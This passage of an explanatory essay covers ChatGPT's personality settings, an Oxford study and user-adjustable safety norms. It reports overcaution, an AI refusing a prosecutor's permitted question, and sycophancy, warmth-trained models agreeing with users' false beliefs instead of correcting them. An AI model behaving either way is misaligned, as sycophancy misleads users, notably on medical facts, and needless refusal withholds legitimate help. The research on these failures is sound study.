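OpenAI's pages on the four settings contain examples but no measurements, and there appears to be no independent test of the settings. When they launched, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is* said it was unclear how much difference they would make. The rewriting audit by Chang and colleagues tested written requests, not the settings, and did so on other dimensions.

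Researchers could easily run a basic test by putting the same questions to ChatGPT at all three steps of one setting and scoring the answers for the quality the setting is meant to change, as well as for accuracy, completeness and length. With only three steps to compare, they would need many questions to rule out chance differences. They would also have to repeat the test whenever OpenAI changed the model or its default personality.

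### What happened when researchers trained models to be warmer

The best evidence on the possible downsides of warmth comes from an Oxford Internet Institute study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The researchers tested models they had trained themselves, not ChatGPT's settings. *Nature* published the study in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

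The researchers began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 model responses. GPT-4o rewrote each response in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten responses: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They checked the effect with an automatic score that measures how much more probable a text is after "The friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer.

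The original and warm models then answered questions with verifiable answers. The warm models' error rates were higher than the originals' by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues put the average increase at 7.4 points, or about one more wrong answer in every 13 questions. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

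The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An emotional statement | 8.9 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotional statement | 12.1 |

In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, and the warm one sympathises and agrees.

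Several checks suggest that warmth itself was responsible. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on one of them. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length still left an average effect of 7.0 points. In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and the resulting error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. The warm and cold rewrites may still have differed in more than warmth, and the researchers compared only 50 of the warm ones with the originals.

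In the experiment closest to a product setting, Ibrahim and colleagues did no training and instead put the instructions for warmth into the system prompts of Llama 70B, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. Accuracy fell here too, but by less and not as consistently across models and tasks. When users stated false beliefs, the drop reached 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama. If ChatGPT's warmth setting works by adding an instruction, this result is more relevant to it than the main one, although OpenAI's wording and models are different. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, its only model in the study, from ChatGPT in February 2026.

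Ibrahim and colleagues are unsure how far the results apply to deployed systems. Companies may use more sophisticated training, and messages that combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question may be rare. But companion apps may train on conversations that are more emotional than those in the study. The researchers suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, which is a task for the multi-objective methods described earlier. A developer who did this would probably want to set a minimum for accuracy, since few users who ask for a friendlier assistant mean to accept more medical errors.

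### Should harmlessness be a setting?

Products mainly let users adjust style, while many research papers let them adjust the weight on harmlessness. Researchers use harmlessness partly because public datasets label it separately and its conflict with helpfulness makes a good test. Those reasons don't establish whether a company should sell a control like MAESTRO's, which can move a response from a refusal to a list of animals to hunt.

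The main objection to a harmlessness weight is that, unlike with a humour weight, the user does not bear all the consequences of a bad setting. A user who sets harmlessness to zero may get help injuring someone else, whose preferences the weight vector does not include. A single number is also a poor way to state a legitimate need. A crime writer may want graphic violence but not working instructions for a poison, and a lower harmlessness weight makes both more likely.

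In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) propose a way to adjust safety norms that avoids both problems. They argue that a single standard ignores differences between cultures and occupations. Game developers need violent dialogue, harassment trainers need examples of discriminatory language, and a publisher in a country that prohibits alcohol may want stories without it. Training a separate model for each group would cost too much.

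In their framework, a customer describes the desired norms in a "safety config", a text that goes into the system prompt. A game company's config, for example, permits blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Only authorised people, such as a company's safety experts, may submit a config. The model provider reviews it, changes it where necessary and gives the customer access to a model that uses the approved version. Ordinary users get this model but do not control the config.

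Zhang and colleagues found that prompting alone was not enough. They scored each answer for helpfulness, from 0 to 1, and made the score negative if the answer did not comply with the config. Refusals therefore count as zero. GPT-4o mini scored 0.281 on their large test. Adding prompts meant to align it to the configs lowered the score to 0.251, and adding five worked examples lowered it to 0.222. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B refused to discuss with a public prosecutor why all the victims in a case were male students of colour, although the config allowed it.

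Zhang and colleagues' solution, CoSAlign, is a form of conditioned preference training. It generates many configs and answers and has a language model judge them to produce the training pairs. They report substantially better control, including for configs absent from training. They used models from 2024, and newer ones may follow a detailed config more reliably without special training.

The case for fixed limits appears in OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions above those of users. Developers and users can change tone and many other defaults, but not a smaller set of rules aimed mostly at serious harm, whatever reason they give. Two arguments for such rules are that a model usually cannot verify who is asking or why,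 and that an attacker needs only one configuration that works.

Zhang and colleagues answer the worry about misuse with their review process, which keeps the adjustable model away from the public. They add that training models to rank instructions by authority, as the Model Spec requires, makes it harder for users to alter a config by writing their own instructions. A defender of fixed limits can reply that reviewers check the text of a config but not every answer the model will give under it. The scoring rule can also miss serious failures because it averages over them. A model that gives 39 perfect answers and one fully helpful answer to a forbidden request scores 0.95 out of 1, even if that one answer explains how to make a weapon. Supporters of adjustable norms can cite the prosecutor's case, in which the model failed by refusing.

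The two positions are largely compatible. A provider could keep a few absolute rules and allow reviewed configs for everything else. The remaining disagreement is about where to draw the line, for instance whether slurs in a game script count as a matter of tone or as serious harm. The warmth study suggests that a control presented as pure style can affect the accuracy of medical answers, which makes any such line harder to draw.

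ChatGPT already applies different safeguards to different people, but OpenAI makes most of the decisions. Since January 2026, OpenAI has estimated which users are under 18 and given them a more protective version. Adults it misclassifies can verify their age with a selfie. Users can also choose tighter restrictions. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI opened to all logged-in users in June 2026, limits ChatGPT's access to the web to reduce the risk that an attacker extracts private data. Controllable Safety Alignment would extend looser norms to organisations whose staff can write and justify a safety configuration. A novelist working alone would still depend on the defaults that the provider lets individual users change.
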